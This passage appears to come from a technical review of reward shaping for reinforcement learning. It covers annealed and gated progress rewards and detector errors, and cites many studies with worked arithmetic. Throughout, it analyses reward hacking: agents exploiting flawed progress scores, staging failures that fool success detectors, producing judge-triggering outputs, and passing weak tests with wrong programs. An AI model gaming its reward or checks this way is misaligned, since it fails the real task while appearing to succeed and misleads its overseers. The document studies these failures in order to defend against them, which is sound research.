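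Behboudian and colleagues conclude that PIES reaches the best policy whatever the quality of the advice. This conclusion relies on the standard convergence conditions for Sarsa, the algorithm that learns Q. Above all, the agent must keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, even as it otherwise settles on the action that looks best. For example, the arm would have to keep letting go in every position where it might hold the cup.

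Real training stops after a limited number of attempts. On a grid of four cells, occasional random moves soon reach the goal despite the advice. But suppose success takes ten particular moves in a row, all of which the advice discourages. If the agent has four actions and moves at random a tenth of the time, each of those moves has a 2.5% chance, and the agent completes the sequence about once in 10¹⁶ attempts. It therefore learns nothing about success while the advice dominates.

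With the bad advice, PIES found the best route on the small grid. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice, and the gain was clearer on a 20-by-20 grid and when balancing a pole on a moving cart. But Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice only on the small grid, and they chose the length of the fade to suit the advice. The best setting was 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good. A designer who doesn't know whether a progress model is reliable can't make that choice in advance.

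### Starting with a short horizon

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, fade guidance out by changing how far ahead the agent plans. Their method, HuRL, starts from a heuristic *h*, a guess at the long-run reward available from each state. A mixing coefficient *m* between 0 and 1 determines how much the agent relies on it:

reward = *r*(*s*, *a*) + (1 − *m*)γ*h*(*s′*)

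discount factor = *m*γ

When *m* is 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward and the guess for the next state. When *m* is 1, the guess disappears and the original task returns. With γ at 0.99, the agent looks ahead roughly 17 steps at *m* = 0.95 and 100 steps at *m* = 1. Training raises *m* over time. (Cheng and colleagues call this coefficient λ, but it rises as the guidance fades, unlike the shaping coefficient.)

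They prove that the gap between a policy's true return and the best possible return is the sum of two terms:

shortfall = bias + regret

The bias comes from solving the altered problem instead of the original one, and it is zero at *m* = 1 for any heuristic. The regret comes from solving the altered problem imperfectly. At *m* = 1 the whole shortfall is regret, including any that arises because the agent stopped exploring. The underlying learning algorithm has to keep the regret small by choosing well in all the states the policy visits, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

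Before *m* reaches 1, the bias can be large. If *h* is within ε of the true best value in every state, apart from a constant, then

bias ≤ [(1 − *m*γ)/(1 − γ)]² · ε

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.35 at *m* = 0.95. It rises to 1.19 at *m* = 0.9, which is too large to rule anything out if success is worth 1.

In a small example, an agent in a corridor of ten cells can take a small reward nearby on the left, or cross a costly cell to reach more reward on the right. The best policy always goes right. The example compares two heuristics, one from a short-sighted policy and one from a policy that moves at random. The random policy earns less from the starting cell, but its values rank the cells in a more useful order. With its heuristic, the best policy for the altered problem already matches the best policy for the original problem at *m* = 0.5. With the short-sighted heuristic,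 the two don't match at 0.5 but do as *m* approaches 1. These are exact solutions, so they don't test whether a learning agent would find the best policy.

Cheng and colleagues also trained simulated robots, with 30 runs per setting. On a reaching task with a sparse reward, robots trained with HuRL learned much faster than those trained on the task reward alone or with potential-based shaping. On a hopping task, the best schedule kept *m* near 0.95 throughout, so the guidance barely faded, and performance fell when they held *m* above 0.98. On a swimming task, they suspect that HuRL settled on a worse solution. The experiments are good evidence that a sound heuristic helps, but weaker evidence that fading removes the effects of a bad one.

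### Letting measured success set the schedule

A fixed schedule ends at a set time whether or not the agent has learned the task. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaces the schedule in PIES with a comparison of measured returns. Before each episode, the agent chooses between the policy it has learned from the advice and the one learned from the true reward. In the simplest version, it uses both equally often until the advice policy's average return falls below the other's, then drops the advice permanently.

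Comparing current returns can favour advice that helps early but limits the agent later. Satsangi and Behboudian used a grid with a reward of 100 in the far corner and gave the agent advice that led to a nearer exit with a reward of 5. The agent kept following the advice when it used a rule that mostly chose the option with the higher past return. It found the larger reward when it used either of two other rules, which estimated how much each option could still improve.

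Those rules assume that more practice never lowers an option's expected return. A progress reward can violate this assumption. In the runs in the previous section, the larger models improved for about 20 steps before their success fell to zero.

Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, use a smoother rule for simulated robot arms. After each attempt, a small vision-language model writes a structured description of what went wrong. Their system, LaGEA, gives a progress reward between −1 and 1 for movement towards the goal and towards states that match the feedback. It adds this reward only where the task reward indicates failure:

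reward on failure = −1 + ρ × progress reward

ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min)(1 − *c*)

A success earns exactly 1. Since ρ is below 1, a failed step always earns less than zero. The competence measure *c* is the larger of two numbers: a moving average of the success rate, and the square of the share of recent steps on which the goal score rose. As *c* rises, the progress reward shrinks.

| Benchmark | Success reward only (%) | Best earlier method (%) | LaGEA (%) |
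|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, fixed goals | 37.0 | 76.0 | 80.0 |
| Meta-World, random goals | 49.8 | 64.6 | 70.4 |
| Fetch | 34.2 | 44.2 | 51.7 |

These success rates are averages over ten Meta-World tasks, with five training runs each, and four Fetch tasks, with three runs each. LaGEA beats the best earlier method by 4 to 7.5 percentage points. When Chowdhury and colleagues removed the adaptive coefficient on a few Meta-World tasks, success fell clearly. That test doesn't separate the benefit of fading the reward from that of restricting it to failures.

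This kind of schedule keeps the progress reward strongest while the policy is failing, which is useful if the reward is helping but harmful if it is causing the failure. Suppose an arm under LaGEA's rule raises its goal score during the first fifth of each attempt, then holds the cup until time runs out. Its success rate is zero, so *c* is 0.2² = 0.04, and ρ stays 96% of the way from its minimum to its maximum. In the Meta-World results, no method inserted a peg, so success never triggered a fade on that task.

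The second part of *c* can also reduce ρ when every attempt fails. If the goal score rises on 90% of steps, *c* is at least 0.81 regardless of success. Lowering ρ this way could weaken a reward that the agent is exploiting, but it could also withdraw useful guidance too early. And because Chowdhury and colleagues set ρ_min above zero, the final objective still includes some progress reward.

### A fade that came too late

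Wang tested two fades of the reward for predicting the next observation. This reward had reduced success to zero when λ stayed constant. Both runs used the 4-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, and λ fell from 0.1 to zero along a cosine curve.

In the slow fade, success began to decline around step 57, when λ had fallen only to about 0.068. It reached zero by about step 85 and did not recover during the last 30 or so steps, when λ was below 0.01.

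The fade gave little protection because λ cancels in all-fail groups where the prediction reward dominates. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.068 therefore hardly weakened the update.

For the same reason, the last 30 steps are an imperfect test of recovery. Wang treats them as effectively training on success alone, but a constant λ of 0.01 was enough to make another run collapse. The prediction reward was probably weak by this stage, because the agent's predictions were nearly perfect and left little variation to amplify. Wang also trained the collapsed model for 50 more steps without the division and again saw no success, which is stronger evidence against recovery.

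The slow-fade agent became more random again. Its entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs, rose to 0.439, about the same as in the collapsed run with a constant λ. But its success rate stayed at zero, so more varied wording evidently didn't produce the sequences of actions that the household tasks required.

The fast fade followed the same curve but finished while success was still in its early improvement. This run did not collapse. Its success rate averaged 40.1% over the last six checks, which is within the range of the success-only runs, so there is no sign that the prediction reward helped. Wang ran each fade only once and measured it only with the small checks made during training.

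The safe period also depended on the model. With a constant λ, the decline began around steps 15 to 20 for the smallest model, 45 for the middle one and 48 for the largest. A fade that ended at step 40 would have finished before the two larger models began to decline, but after the smallest had. Wang could identify these periods only after the models collapsed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise says that the relationship between how fast a reward changes and how stable the learner remains is unresolved.

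A designer could instead start the fade when training shows signs of trouble. Wang's warning triggers when entropy has fallen, prediction accuracy is at least 95%, and rollouts last at least 95% of the permitted length. In tests on runs that were not used to set its thresholds, the warning came 13, 53 and 73 steps before the three collapses. It gave at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. Wang did not test whether starting a fade at the warning would have prevented a collapse.

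### Why training on success alone may not repair the policy

Once λ is zero, the policy can improve only by learning from its own successes, and its success rate at that point determines how many it gets.

| Success rate when λ reaches zero | Groups of eight with at least one success | Expected successes in 960 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 96 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 9.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1 |
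| 0.01% | 0.08% | about 0.1 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups contain only failures and so provide no learning signal. Holding the cup no longer earns a reward, but training doesn't discourage it either. The arm therefore keeps holding the cup until a rare success occurs, and one success may change the policy very little.

The last column uses 960 rollouts because Wang's agent produced that many in 30 training steps. A policy with a 0.1% success rate would have a 38% chance of producing no successes in that many rollouts. The slow fade therefore shows only that recovery did not happen in the time available, not that it was impossible.

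A robot that learns a value for each action can also learn to let go. As the arm repeatedly holds the cup without reward, the estimated value of holding falls towards zero. Letting go then becomes the better choice if its estimated value is above zero, which requires at least one earlier success to have raised it. The designer also has to recalculate any stored rewards with the new λ, as HuRL does with its stored experience. Otherwise, the robot keeps learning from old rollouts in which holding the cup is still rewarded.

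If training always found the best policy for the current reward, fading the progress reward out completely would not reduce true success, even if that reward had been badly wrong. With a real learner, fading does not limit how much true success can be lost. Wang's slow-fade run had a success rate of 0%, compared with 49.5% for the matching success-only run.

The success rate during the fade is therefore as important as the final value of λ. If a designer removes the progress reward when the success rate has fallen to 10%, more than half of groups of eight still contain a success, so the policy could plausibly recover. If the success rate has already fallen to 0.1%, restoring a policy saved before the decline will probably work better than continuing with λ at zero.

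## Does paying for progress only after verified success stop the exploitation?

Annealing leaves the flawed reward in place for the early part of training, when the arm is forming its habits. A gate removes it from failed rollouts from the first step, by counting progress only in rollouts that succeed:

return = S(1 + λP)

RARM's confidence gate relied on the progress model's own output, so a bad score could open it. Here the success detector decides. (This section assumes that the detector is right. The next one drops that assumption.)

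With λ at 0.25, placing the cup on the shelf still returns 1.25, and holding it above the shelf now returns 0. Letting go is therefore better than holding whenever its success rate is above zero.

### What the gate guarantees

Suppose a policy succeeds with probability *p*, and its successful rollouts have an average progress credit of Q. Its average return is *p*(1 + λQ), which lies between *p* and *p*(1 + λ). A less successful policy 1 has its best chance against policy 2 when the progress model gives all of policy 1's successes a score of 1 and all of policy 2's a score of 0. Even then it earns more only if

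*p₁* > *p₂*/(1 + λ)

With λ at 0.25, policy 1 needs at least 80% of the better policy's success rate to win. A policy that never succeeds earns nothing, so it can't win, although it can under a cap alone. The table compares the two safeguards, assuming that training finds the policy with the highest return and that progress scores can range from 0 to 1.

| Highest success rate any policy can reach | Lowest possible success rate with a cap of 0.25 | Lowest possible success rate with the gate, λ = 0.25 |
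|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 12% |
| 20% | 0% | 16% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% |
| 80% | 55% | 64% |
| 100% | 75% | 80% |

The remaining loss comes from errors in how the model scores successes. Suppose the arm can reach the shelf from the front, where the camera can always see the cup, or from behind, where the arm hides it. The front route succeeds 75% of the time, and the model scores those successes 1. The rear route succeeds 90% of the time, but the model scores those successes 0. The average reward is 0.94 for the front route and 0.90 for the rear route, so the reward favours the less reliable route.

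If P is the score of the last state, and the model recognises a finished task, P is 1 for every success. The return is then 1.25 × S, which is safe but gives the agent no information beyond the success reward. A gated progress reward is useful only if it measures how the agent reached the goal, such as the quality of its reasoning or search. Most experiments with gates therefore come from work on language models.

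### Why success needs a reward of its own

Some designers multiply the two rewards, so the return is S × P. Failures still earn nothing, but the reward for a success is now just its progress score. A policy that always succeeds with an average progress score of 0.1 has an average return of 0.1, while one that succeeds 20% of the time with a score of 1 averages 0.2. Without the 1 in the formula, a low enough progress score can cancel any advantage in success rate.

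In *HaPRL*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) use this product to train agents that answer questions about large images by zooming in on parts of them. The team recorded how people searched the same images for 1,104 questions. If the agent's answer is correct, a vision-language model scores the agent's search from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the human search.

In practice, the scores varied much less than the formula allows. For one 4-billion-parameter model, correct rollouts averaged between 0.66 and 0.89, depending on the benchmark and the training method. The reward doesn't enforce this range, but if average scores stay within it, a less successful policy needs about three-quarters of the better one's success rate to earn a higher average reward.

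With this reward, the same model averaged 44.26% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 33.98% for training on correct answers alone. Three other models gained between 2.48 and 6.34 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also tested a badly wrong progress reward by pairing each question with the human search from a different question. Accuracy fell to 28.63%, 5.35 points below training on correct answers alone. The gate was in place throughout, so this is direct evidence that a wrong progress reward can reduce true success even when only correct answers earn it.

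A small reward for success gives little more protection against exploitation than no reward for success. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) gives a correct answer to a visual reasoning problem 0.25, plus up to 0.8625 if its intermediate results match those of a reference solution. Leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting, a policy whose correct answers all match fully could earn more than a better policy whose answers never match, with only about 22% of its success rate. The matching rule also has a known flaw, which is that a valid solution by another route may produce different intermediate results and lose most of the credit.

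### When every rollout succeeds

The gate stops λ from cancelling in all-fail groups, because their returns are all 0. But λ now cancels in groups where every rollout succeeds. The returns in such a group are 1 + λP, so after GRPO's division by the standard deviation, only the differences in P remain.

Suppose one way of placing the cup always succeeds and gets a progress score of 0, while another succeeds 95% of the time and gets a score of 1. With λ at 0.0025, the reliable method has the higher average return, 1 against 0.952. In a group with four rollouts of each method, there is an 81% chance that all eight succeed, in which case the less reliable method has an advantage of 1. Its average advantage over all such groups is about 0.74, so training favours it even though λ is small.

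This takeover is less dangerous than the one in all-fail groups because it weakens as failures become more common. More groups then contain a failure, and those groups favour the more reliable method. With four rollouts of each method, the less reliable one loses its advantage when its success rate is about 75%. The guarantee for λ = 0.0025 would have limited the loss in success rate to a quarter of a percentage point. To get that protection, a designer has to leave out the division, as Wang did.

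### What happened without the gate

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, removed the gate from a reward for mathematical proofs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 105 problems, each made up of three linked questions, and supplied solutions to the first two as hints during training. Another language model judged whether the last proof was correct and scored its reasoning from 1 to 5. A wrong proof earned 0, and a correct one earned

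0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, score/4)

The lowest score was 1, so a correct proof always earned at least 0.7. By the same argument as before, a less successful policy needs at least 70% of the better one's success rate to earn a higher average reward.

| Version of the reward | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a high process score |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate (wrong answers earn 0) | 45.65% | 0% |
| Soft gate (wrong answers can earn some credit) | 41.30% | 18.7% |
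| No gate | 39.13% | 34.2% |

The accuracy figures favour the hard gate, but its lead over no gate is only three problems on a 46-problem test set. Another experiment in the paper suggests how much of that lead could be chance. Each training group held two rollouts. If the method divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, the better rollout gets the same advantage however small the difference in reward. Changing the base reward from 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.7 never changes which rollout is better, so it should then make no difference to training. Yet accuracy was 45.65% at 0.6, 42.75% at 0.5 and 42.03% at 0.7.

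Tu and colleagues call the last column of the table the reward-hacking rate, but it counts wrong answers with a process score of 3 or more. Such an answer may be an honest attempt with sound steps and one mistake. The 0% is also hard to take literally. The judge gives whole-number scores, and no more than 3 to a wrong answer. If no wrong answer had scored 3, the average over all test answers could have been at most

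0.4565 × 5 + 0.5435 × 2 = 3.37

The reported average is 3.89, so the 0% probably counts process credit that the reward gave to wrong answers. That credit is zero by definition under a hard gate, and the 0% therefore isn't evidence that the model stopped writing plausible wrong proofs.

Verma describes a clearer case of exploitation in an agent that answered questions with a search tool. The first reward simply added a correctness score (F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer) to a reward for answers supported by the retrieved text. It then subtracted penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and invalid actions. By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, and doubling the maximum answer length did not prevent another collapse.

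Verma then multiplied the extra terms, whose total is A here, by a gate that opens as the answer improves:

return = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · A

The logistic function σ rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1, so the gate as a whole rises from 0 to 0.73. Two invented answers illustrate the effect.

| Answer | F1 | A | Plain sum | Gated return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well supported but mostly wrong | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
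| More accurate but poorly supported | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The first answer scores higher under the plain sum, but the second scores higher under the gated return. But the gate blocks penalties as well as rewards, so an agent that makes fifty pointless searches and then answers wrongly receives no penalty for those searches.

Verma prefers this gate to a hard one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward, so that can't be why the gate helps. It more likely helps because F1 gives nearly correct answers some credit, so fewer groups have identical returns.

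In Verma's comparisons, the agent without the gate kept training but did worse, and an agent trained on F1 alone collapsed and called its tools too often. The extra reward terms were evidently useful as well as exploitable. It is unclear how much the final design gained, because two tests of the best agent, with 500 samples per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. *Posterior-GRPO* (2025) applies a similar rule to writing programs, counting a score for the model's reasoning only if the program passes its tests.

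### The price of the gate

Like the success reward alone, the gated reward gives no training signal when every rollout in a group fails. The progress score affects the update only when a group contains at least two successes to compare, because dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a single success among eight rollouts an advantage of 2.65 whatever its progress score.

| Success rate | Groups of eight with at least two successes |
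|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 96% |

At a 5% success rate, the progress reward makes no difference in 94% of groups. On hard tasks, the gate protects success largely by switching off the progress reward.

Verma warns of this and suggests gating only some of the extra rewards. Rewards for valid commands and penalties for unsafe actions would always apply. A form-filling agent would also earn credit for progress that a program can confirm, such as a field containing the correct value, but not for clicking on the field. Only rewards for efficiency and style would require success. This keeps some signal in groups where every attempt fails, but the gate's guarantee no longer covers the ungated rewards, so they need their own cap.

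### Using the progress model only when everything fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the word "gate" for almost the opposite rule. If a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, the method trains on correctness alone. It uses the process reward model only when every answer in the group is wrong. If every answer is correct, the group contributes nothing to training.

When every attempt in a group fails, each step receives its own score plus the scores of all later steps. GRPO then turns these sums into advantages with its usual subtraction and division. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum, or multiplying every sum by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. The proof doesn't cover errors that rank one failure above another, such as a high score for holding the cup. The sums also give early steps more credit when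 more steps follow, so a padded wrong answer might still benefit.

Except in groups where every rollout succeeds, VeriGate's rule is close to using GRPO with the plain sum S + λP and a very small λ. Wang's agents collapsed under such a reward, so the rule offers no general protection against a score that the agent can raise without succeeding.

The results in mathematics were better. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 27.8% over six benchmarks with the full method, 24.8% with ordinary GRPO on correctness alone, and 21.7% when the process model supplied the reward for every group. Restricting the process model to groups in which every attempt failed therefore turned a loss of about three points against ordinary GRPO into a gain of about three. However, more than two-thirds of the gain came from a single benchmark, and a corrected version of GRPO, also trained on correctness alone, reached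 26.6%.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained on problems for which an earlier model had produced no correct answer. Verified success on these problems was 1.6% with their method and 1.7% when the process score was the only reward. Their method's solutions scored much better under a second process model not used in training, which suggests that the policy exploited the first one less. Even so, the process model barely helped the policy solve these problems, which were the ones it was meant to help with.

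### Paying for progress only in failures

Fei, Wang and colleagues reverse the gate itself. In *SRPO* (2025), their method for training robot policies, a success earns exactly 1 and a failure earns progress credit:

return = S + (1 − S)λP

To measure progress, a pretrained video model converts each rollout into a list of numbers that summarises what happened. The method groups the successful rollouts in the current batch by similarity and measures how far each failure is from the centre of the nearest group. Closer failures earn more credit, but the credit is relative to the other failures, so an average failure earns about half of the maximum, however badly it went.

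Fei and colleagues started from a policy trained on one demonstration per task. In simulation, its average success across the four groups of LIBERO tasks rose from 48.9% to 99.2%. Success on the hardest group, which has long tasks, rose from 17.3% to 98.6% in 219 training steps. Much of this improvement may not need a progress reward, since earlier systems trained on success alone had reached 96.9% and 98.0%, although they started from different policies and one used more camera views. In direct comparisons on two of the groups, the progress reward made learning faster, especially on the long tasks.

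Of the five weights tested, λ = 0.8 performed best, followed by 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. All successes earn the same reward, so errors in scoring them have no effect, and no policy can earn more than one that always succeeds. The guarantee is weak for less successful policies. If we treat P as a fixed score between 0 and 1, a policy that never succeeds but always looks close can earn 0.8 at λ = 0.8, more than a policy with a 75% success rate earns if its failures score 0.

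Holding the cup above the shelf would probably exploit this reward, because a rollout that does everything except let go closely resembles a success. Suppose one of eight rollouts places the cup and earns 1, one holds it above the shelf and earns 0.7, and the other six earn 0.3 each. The advantages are 2.25 for placing the cup, 1.05 for holding it and −0.55 for the rest. Training therefore reinforces holding the cup even though the group contains a success. With the gated return, holding it would have an advantage of −0.38.

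The error matters less if the policy improves anyway. If five of the eight rollouts place the cup, one holds it and two earn 0.3, the average return is 0.79, so training discourages holding. In the LIBERO experiments, the policy already succeeded often enough to get through the risky stage, so they don't show what would happen to an arm that rarely lets go.

### Which design suits which success rate

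When fewer than about 1% of rollouts succeed, the policy learns little from either rewarding progress only in successes or comparing failures with recent successes. At a 1% success rate, a batch of 64 rollouts has a 53% chance of containing no successes, and Fei and colleagues' comparison needs at least one. A progress score from another source, such as demonstrations, can still distinguish the failures, but the designer must then rely on a cap on the progress reward and leave out the division by the standard deviation. Starting from a better policy, trained on demonstrations, avoids the problem.

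When the success rate is between a few per cent and roughly half, most of the unused information is in the failures, and giving credit for failures is the more useful design. However, its guarantee is also weakest in this range. With λ at 0.25 instead of 0.8, if the best policy succeeds 50% of the time, the highest-return policy must succeed at least 33% of the time. If the best success rate is 25% or lower, there is no guarantee.

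Once most rollouts succeed, few failures remain to learn from, and the gated return can improve how the agent succeeds with a known limit on how much the success rate can fall. With λ at 0.25 and no division by the standard deviation, the loss is at most a fifth of the best achievable success rate. No experiment has compared these designs on the same task, so the guidance on when to use each is based on arithmetic. A designer could switch to the gated return as measured success rises, but should keep the 1 in its formula so that a success with a low progress score still earns most of the reward.

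## What if the success detector is wrong?

The gated return still rewards a failure if the success detector classifies it as a success. Suppose the detector classifies a cup held above the shelf as a cup on the shelf. The arm then receives the full reward of 1 for holding it there, plus λ times a progress score that is probably high.

A false positive is a failure that the detector accepts, and a false negative is a success that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of failures that the detector accepts, and the true positive rate is the share of successes that it accepts.

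Training uses the detector's verdict, D, instead of true success, so errors in D affect every safeguard. A cap keeps the progress reward below the reward for any rollout the detector accepts, even one that failed the task. Annealing phases out the progress reward, so training ends on D alone. Policy-invariant shaping preserves whichever policy is best under D.

### Random errors

Some errors leave the best policy unchanged. If the detector accepts every success with one probability (TPR, the true positive rate) and every failure with another (FPR, the false positive rate), a policy with success rate *p* earns on average

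*p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR = FPR + J*p*

where J = TPR − FPR. For any J above zero, a policy that succeeds more often also earns more.

Detector errors do make success count for less relative to the progress reward. If progress scores can take any value from 0 to 1, a cap of λ = 0.25 limits the loss in success rate to 25 percentage points with a perfect detector. When J is 0.5, each point of success adds half as much reward, so the limit rises to 50 points. The general limit is λ/J.

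A gate is least reliable on hard tasks, where few rollouts succeed. If the detector accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, and the policy succeeds 5% of the time, about 68% of the rollouts that pass the gate and receive a progress reward are failures.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to training with GRPO. Let *b* be the share of wrong answers that a model gives to a problem. Right answers earn TPR on average and wrong ones earn FPR. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. In its simplest form, their result is

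rate of change of *b* = −η · (J/σ) · [*b*(1 − *b*)]²

where η is the learning rate. The factor *b*(1 − *b*) appears once because training needs both right and wrong answers to compare. It appears again because a given change in the model's preferences hardly moves a probability that is already close to 0 or 1.

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is above zero, keep their share if it is zero, and take over if it is below zero. Random errors with a positive J slow learning but don't change where it ends. (If the model never gives a right answer, *b* is 1 and nothing changes.)

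The slowdown is greatest when success is rare. By this formula, the detector with rates of 90% and 10% gives 80% of a perfect detector's learning speed when half of the answers are right, but about a quarter when 1% are right.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on a 3-billion-parameter model that wrote Python programs. They checked each program with a test suite, then flipped the verdict at random with chosen probabilities. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems. The results are averages over five runs.

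| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The runs with a J of 0.3 were still well behind the error-free runs after 1,410 steps, and the experiment was too short to show whether they would catch up. False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J. The formula predicts this early in training. At a success rate of 12.8%, learning should be about 2.3 times as fast when all the errors are false negatives as when they are all false positives.

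### When one kind of failure passes more often

Rad and colleagues flipped each verdict independently, so every kind of failure was equally likely to pass. With a real detector, the agent may be able to find a kind of failure that passes more often than others.

Suppose an arm that tries to place the cup on the shelf succeeds 60% of the time. The detector accepts 90% of these successes and rejects all the failures, so the arm earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The arm could instead prop the cup in front of the shelf, so that it looks on camera as if it is on the shelf. If the detector accepts this 70% of the time, the arm earns an average of 0.70. Training then favours a policy that never succeeds, and switching to it lowers the success rate from 60% to 0%.

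A gate doesn't prevent this. With λ at 0.25, genuine attempts earn at most 0.54 × 1.25 = 0.675, while the staged failure earns 0.70 even if the progress model gives it no credit.

An ordinary test of the detector would not reveal the problem either. If 1% of the failures in the test set were staged in this way, the false positive rate would be 0.7% and J would be 0.893.

A staged failure earns more than a genuine attempt whenever the detector accepts staged failures more often than genuine attempts both succeed and are accepted. An arm that succeeds 5% of the time earns an average of 0.045 per attempt, while a staged failure that fools the detector once in 20 attempts earns 0.05. Hard tasks therefore need a much more accurate detector than easy ones.

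A stricter detector can help even if it rejects more real successes. *VLAW* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge robot attempts and found its yes-or-no answers too optimistic. Accepting an attempt only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives. If a similar threshold lowered the acceptance rate from 90% to 60% for real successes and from 70% to 30% for the staged failure, genuine attempts would earn 0.36 and staging 0.30.

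*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested detector errors that depend on what the model writes, and concluded that neither the overall error rate nor J reliably predicts the outcome. The figures below are for arithmetic problems and come from *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). With a correct detector, the model reached 85.6% success. Success fell to 0.6% when the detector wrongly accepted answers with the trigger "python", and levelled off at 64.3% when the trigger was opening with "Certainly". The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, which fits the calculation above, since a model that can solve most of the problems earns more reward by solving them. The damage also depended on how often the model produced the trigger before training.

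Language models that act as judges have unintended triggers that make them accept bad answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Training the judge to reject the known tricks prevented these collapses, but a new search found other tricks that the judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

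Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. They found no theory comparable to Rad and colleagues' for errors an agent can exploit. The evidence is also narrow, as 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

### Test suites that accept the same wrong programs

A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so its errors aren't random, and they aren't planted either. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of such errors using MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and an extended version that adds about 105 tests per task. Some training runs rewarded the model for passing the original tests, and others for passing the extra ones. The runs were otherwise the same, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 250 tasks, 400 training steps and five random seeds per reward.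 Zhang preregistered the main analysis, including a 1.5-percentage-point margin for calling the weak tests no worse.

On new tasks, the runs with the weak tests finished 0.20 points behind, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. About 15% of their rewarded rollouts were false positives, both early in training and at the end. Zhang then trained two other models for 800 steps and again found no growth in that share, though for one of them a moderate rise could easily have gone undetected.

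False positives were heavily concentrated in tasks whose tests had accepted a wrong program before training. On those tasks, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Zhang had identified these tasks by sampling only 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running both sets of tests. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of all false positives.

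An audit found that about 48% of the false positives were actually wrong programs, so roughly half of the misdirected reward went to programs with real bugs. The other false positives came from problems such as faulty extra tests, invalid test inputs and time limits.

J was well above zero overall, so Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that wrong programs will gradually disappear. The share of wrong programs fell in one of the three models and stayed flat in the other two. A likely reason is that a wrong program that always passes earns exactly as much as a correct one, so J is zero for that error and training doesn't favor the correct program.

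It is less obvious why the false positives didn't spread, since a wrong program that always passes should get more reward than genuine attempts that sometimes fail. Perhaps there was no general trick to learn, because the wrong programs were specific to their tasks. In the largest cluster, all 55 were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and Zhang found no sign that training added new ones. A larger model, or one trained for much longer, might still learn a trick that works across tasks.

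### How often robot detectors are wrong

For robots, the detector is often a vision-language model applied to a recording of the attempt. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. J is twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1. The table gives results for four of the detectors, with separate figures for assembly tasks in which parts must fit together.

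| Detector | Balanced accuracy, all sources | J | Balanced accuracy, assembly | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Flash was the best detector overall, and no detector scored above 0.60 on assembly. If these errors were random, training on RoboReward's verdicts would be slow in general and would make no progress on assembly tasks.

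RoboReward-8B did much better in its developers' own tests. *RoboReward* (2026) ranks it fourth of 22 models on a benchmark from the same project, and it worked better than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as a reward for training real robots. On the wider range of sources, Navasardyan and colleagues found it less accurate than the general-purpose model it was built from (0.62 against 0.68). A detector that is accurate on familiar data can therefore be less accurate on a new robot.

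RoboReward's false positives also appeared during training. Liang and colleagues found that it often gave its top score when a robot in a cluttered scene handled the wrong object. Of the 51 attempts it accepted, 45 were failures.

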